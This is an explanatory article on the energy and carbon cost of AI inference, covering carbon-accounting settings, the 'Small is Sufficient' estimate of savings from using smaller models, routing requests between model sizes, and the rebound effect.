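By default, the dashboard calculates carbon emissions as if the electricity came from on-site gas generators, at 640 grams per kilowatt-hour, and adds 45% overhead for cooling and power conversion. Google reports 94 grams, after counting its clean-energy purchases, and 9% overhead. Users can change both settings, which matters because the choice of carbon intensity alone changes the result by a factor of about seven. The dashboard is free, but companies can pay to have its metrics built into their carbon accounts, according to Trellis, a sustainability news site. The group has published its data, so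 others can check the estimates.

### Tiers are not sizes

If the fourfold gap between tiers were the effect of model size, a light tier would need to succeed only 22.5% of the time to match the energy per successful answer of a capable tier that succeeds 90% of the time. For a short question, it probably would. For agents, the earlier formula for long tasks shows that, at an energy ratio of 4, a model that gets 95% of steps right loses its energy advantage over one that gets 99% right after about 34 steps.

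But the companies don't disclose how many total or active parameters their models have. Opus may be four or twenty times the size of Haiku, and the two may differ in design, numerical precision and the hardware they run on. CLEER already infers energy from speed, so dividing its results by a guessed size would add a second source of uncertainty.

Data on answer quality are missing as well. Elsworth and colleagues plot the Gemini figure against a score from public votes on chatbot answers. That score ranks models by preference but doesn't measure the share of answers that were good enough. CLEER's dashboard gives energy and carbon. Comparing two tiers per acceptable answer would require the energy, answer length and success rate of both models on the same requests. Providers could supply the energy and answer length from their own records. Gamazaychikov told Heatmap News that companies that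 dispute the estimates should publish data to prove them wrong.

### A worldwide estimate of the savings

da Silva Barros, Giroire and colleagues (2025), in *Small is Sufficient*, estimate what would happen if everyone stopped using models larger than their task requires. They cover language, speech, images and forecasting. For each task they take the models on a public leaderboard, discard those that score 5% or more below the best, and choose from the rest the model with the highest score per parameter. Everyone using a larger model is then assumed to switch to that one, and everyone using a smaller model stays put.

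| Task | Best model and score | Chosen model and score | Energy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text generation | Qwen2 72B: 0.6 | InternLM2.5 7B: 0.6 | 4.4 |
| Programming | OpenCodeInterpreter 33B: 55.8 | CodeQwen1.5 7B: 55.1 | 2.8 |
| Mathematical reasoning | Qwen 14B: 22.3 | Mistral 7B: 18.2 | 1.6 |
| Translation | T5 11B: 32.1 | T5 0.7B: 32.0 | 4.0 |
| Speech recognition | Canary 1B: 33.3 | Whisper 0.07B: 29.5 | 5.1 |

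The translation row compares two sizes of T5. The larger has 15 times as many parameters and uses four times as much energy, but scores 0.1 points higher. The programming comparison is nearly as clear, although the models come from different developers.

Switching to the recommended models would cut AI's energy use by 27.8%, or 31.9 TWh in 2025, which da Silva Barros and colleagues equate to the output of five nuclear reactors. The reduction ranges from 1% to 98% depending on the task. It is small where most people already use small models, as in image classification, and above 80% for speech recognition and time-series forecasting, where large models are popular. Average quality would rise by 4%, because many people use models that are larger and worse than the recommended one. If everyone switched to the best model instead, energy use would rise by 111%.

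### How far the estimate can be trusted

The 5% tolerance largely determines how much energy the switch saves. With a looser limit, the estimated saving grows to as much as 74%, but average quality falls by 16%. Energy per unit of quality would still fall, so it can't be used to set the limit. Even a 5% drop in quality can be large. If the best model gets 90% of answers right, a model 5% below it gets 85.5% right and gives 45% more wrong answers.

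In four tasks, including speech recognition, no smaller model came within the study's 5% limit, so the researchers accepted a larger loss, up to 18.2%. The scores in the table also imply a loss of 18% in mathematical reasoning, which isn't one of those four tasks.

The energy figures for the largest language models are extrapolations. da Silva Barros and colleagues measured the energy used by smaller models handling one request at a time, fitted a curve relating energy to parameter count, and extended it to models too big for their machine. This gave the ratio of 4.4 between the 73B and 8B text models. Delavande and colleagues measured a ratio of 2.5 between Llama models close to those two sizes when requests shared a batch. At that ratio, moving a user from the large model to the small one would save 60% of the energy instead of 77%. For closed models such as GPT-4, even the parameter counts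 are estimates by outsiders.

A more serious problem is that the study weights each task's percentage saving by how often people download models for it from Hugging Face, or by web visits for closed models. Downloads don't measure requests, and some tasks can use far more energy per request than others. Suppose two tasks have equal weight and receive the same number of requests. One uses 1 unit of energy per request and could save 80% of it, and the other uses 100 units and could save 10%. The simple average is 45%, but the true saving is about 11%. Depending on which tasks use the most energy, the real worldwide figure could be well above or below 27.8%.

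The total saving in terawatt-hours also depends on the baseline, which is about 115 TWh by these figures. Many forecasts multiply the number of processors by their maximum power, which gives an upper limit (University of Michigan, 2026). The Microsoft researchers estimate that ten billion ordinary chat queries a day would use about 2.7 TWh a year, or 6.2 TWh if a tenth of them needed long reasoning. The projected saving of 31.9 TWh is more than five times the higher figure, so most of it would have to come from agents, images, speech and other kinds of AI, or else the baseline is too high.

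The study makes a good case that many people use a larger model than they need. Its comparisons for single tasks are useful, but its worldwide total is too uncertain for planning.

### Sending each request to the right model

An operator can use models of several sizes, with a router that sends each request to the smallest model predicted to handle it adequately. Unlike trying the small model first, routing doesn't require checking an answer, but the model is chosen before there is any output from the small model to judge.

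The most that routing can save, compared with sending everything to the large model, is

share of requests the small model can handle × (1 − small model's energy ÷ large model's energy)

With the earlier figures of 70%, 0.1 Wh and 0.3 Wh, the limit is 47%. It depends heavily on the mix of requests, which is one reason the earlier simulations of perfect sorting gave savings as different as 14% and 80%.

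Real routers make mistakes, which mainly lower the quality of the answers. The estimates below assume that the large model answers 90% of any group of requests correctly, and they leave out the energy the router uses.

| Method | Energy per request | Requests answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Large model for everything | 0.30 Wh | 90% |
| Perfect router | 0.16 Wh | 97% |
| Router that chooses correctly 80% of the time | 0.18 Wh | 90% |
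| Coin toss | 0.20 Wh | 80% |

Choosing between the large and small models by coin toss cuts energy use by a third, so a report that a router saves that much doesn't show that the router works unless it also gives the share of acceptable answers. The 80% router wastes energy when it sends easy requests to the large model, but it offsets part of this by sending hard requests to the small one, where they fail. It therefore uses about as much energy as the perfect router, but its accuracy is seven points lower.

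The router's own energy use should be small if it only reads the request. By the H100 estimates, an 8B model would use about 5.5 joules (0.0015 Wh) to read 500 tokens, just over 1% of the 0.12 Wh that the 80% router saves. A router that wrote out its reasoning would use more, but still much less than the saving if the reasoning were short and the router ran in a full batch. Google's total includes the models that route Gemini prompts, but Elsworth and colleagues don't report what share of the energy those models use.

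Splitting traffic between models gives each one fewer requests, so its batches are smaller and its processors are idle for longer. Google found that prompts sent to models with little traffic used a disproportionate amount of energy. On a service with few requests, keeping a second model ready may use up the whole saving, as trying the small model first can.

*Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* cites routers that kept 97% of response quality while cutting costs by a factor of two to four. If energy fell as much as cost, each acceptable answer would take much less energy. But it may not, since CLEER found that the cheaper model had the higher estimated energy use in a fifth of comparisons. *Energy Use of AI Inference* also estimates that turning reasoning off where it isn't needed can cut energy per query by a factor of five or more. For an operator whose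 model reasons by default, that may be a better first step than adding a second model.

### Whether cheaper answers lead to more use

Lower energy per answer doesn't guarantee lower energy use overall. If smaller models make answers cheaper and faster, people may ask for more of them, or developers may build products that call a model hundreds of times. Economists call this the rebound effect. It cancels a saving completely when use grows by a large enough factor:

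growth in use that cancels the saving = 1 ÷ (1 − share of energy saved)

A saving of 27.8% disappears if use grows by 39% as a result. The perfect router's 47% saving disappears if use grows by 88%, and the saving from switching from a capable tier to a light one, which uses a quarter of the energy, disappears if use quadruples.

Heavier use may offset efficiency gains, and agents are the clearest example. CLEER estimates that a typical agent session uses as much energy as 27 chats. Few people would run agents routinely if each token used as much energy, and cost as much, as it did a few years ago. CLEER also found no meaningful relationship between a model's release date and its energy use for a fixed number of tokens, possibly because developers use efficiency gains to make models more capable rather than to reduce energy use.

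Total emissions are growing too. Joshi (2026), in *BRIEFING*, estimates that AI may already emit more over its life cycle than all international aviation. This growth doesn't prove rebound. Some of it would have happened without any gain in efficiency, because people also use AI more as it improves and as companies build it into other products. Measuring rebound would require knowing how much use rises when the price falls and quality stays the same.

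The Microsoft researchers accept that rebound can increase total energy use, but expect efficiency to moderate the growth. They note that past forecasts did not account for such gains. A 1999 forecast was that the internet could take half of the US electricity supply by 2010, but data centres' share peaked that year at around 2%. A 2015 projection of 8,000 TWh a year for the world's data centres by 2030 has since come down to 600–800 TWh. These examples show that alarming forecasts can be wrong by a factor of ten or more, but not that efficiency will outpace demand this time. The researchers also work for a company that sells AI services.

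Rebound also doesn't change which model uses less energy for a given answer. If an office has 10,000 letters to sort, a small model that does the job well uses less energy than a large one, and the number of letters stays the same. The objection is strongest where demand has no natural limit, as with agents that can always explore another option.

When processors are scarce, a company with more demand than it can serve will keep every processor busy whichever model it runs. Moving to a smaller model lets it serve more people with about the same electricity. The number of acceptable answers per kilowatt-hour rises, but the company's total energy use falls only if it switches processors off or buys fewer of them.
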